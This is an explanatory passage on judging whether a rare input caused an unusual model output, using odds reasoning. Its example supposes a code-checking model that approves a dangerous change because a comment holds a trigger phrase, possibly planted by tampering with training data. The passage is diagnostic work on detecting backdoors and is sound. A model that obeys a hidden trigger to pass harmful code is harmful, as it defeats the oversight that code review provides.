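Rare inputs do have one advantage, which is that a single case can be stronger evidence of their effect. Suppose one output in 1,000 is abusive, and we find that the prompt for one of these outputs contains a word that appears in one prompt in 1,000. If the word has no effect, the chance of finding it there was one in 1,000. If it causes half of all abusive outputs, the chance was about one in two. Finding it therefore multiplies the odds that it causes them by about 500. For a word that appears in half of all prompts, a single case could multiply the odds by at most 2, because of the same ceiling that limits pointwise mutual information.

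A word's rarity makes its effect easier to detect from a single case, but it doesn't make an effect more likely. If we initially gave the rare word a one in ten chance of being responsible, we should now be about 98% sure that it was. If we initially gave it one chance in a million, the probability is still only about 0.05%. As with the irregular sequence, a long prompt is bound to contain something improbable. It may contain dozens of rare names, numbers and phrases, and finding any one of them would multiply the odds that it was responsible in much the same way.

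Singling out the unusual input is therefore reasonable under three conditions:

1. We have said which other output we are comparing the actual one with.
2. The cases we compare it with share the other inputs that might matter.
3. We have a reason, apart from its rarity, to expect the input to have an effect.

Suppose a model that checks computer code approves a dangerous change, and a comment in the code contains the phrase "blue walrus". If the model approves nearly everything, there is no unusual output for the phrase to explain. If it normally rejects dangerous changes, we should compare this one with other dangerous changes that had the same instructions but not the phrase. If this change was also ten times as long as those, its length might have been the cause. The phrase is also just one oddity among many unless we have a reason to suspect it. We would have one if outsiders could have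 tampered with the model's training data, or if the same phrase had appeared in an earlier dangerous change that the model approved.

When all three conditions hold, the phrase is a good candidate, and we can reasonably act on it before running any test. If we can still use the model, we should delete the phrase and run the prompt again, several times if the answers vary.

The phrase also has to be unusual among the cases we are comparing. If "Blue Walrus" is the company's name and appears at the top of every file, it can't by itself explain why the model approved this change, even if its surprisal is high in ordinary English.
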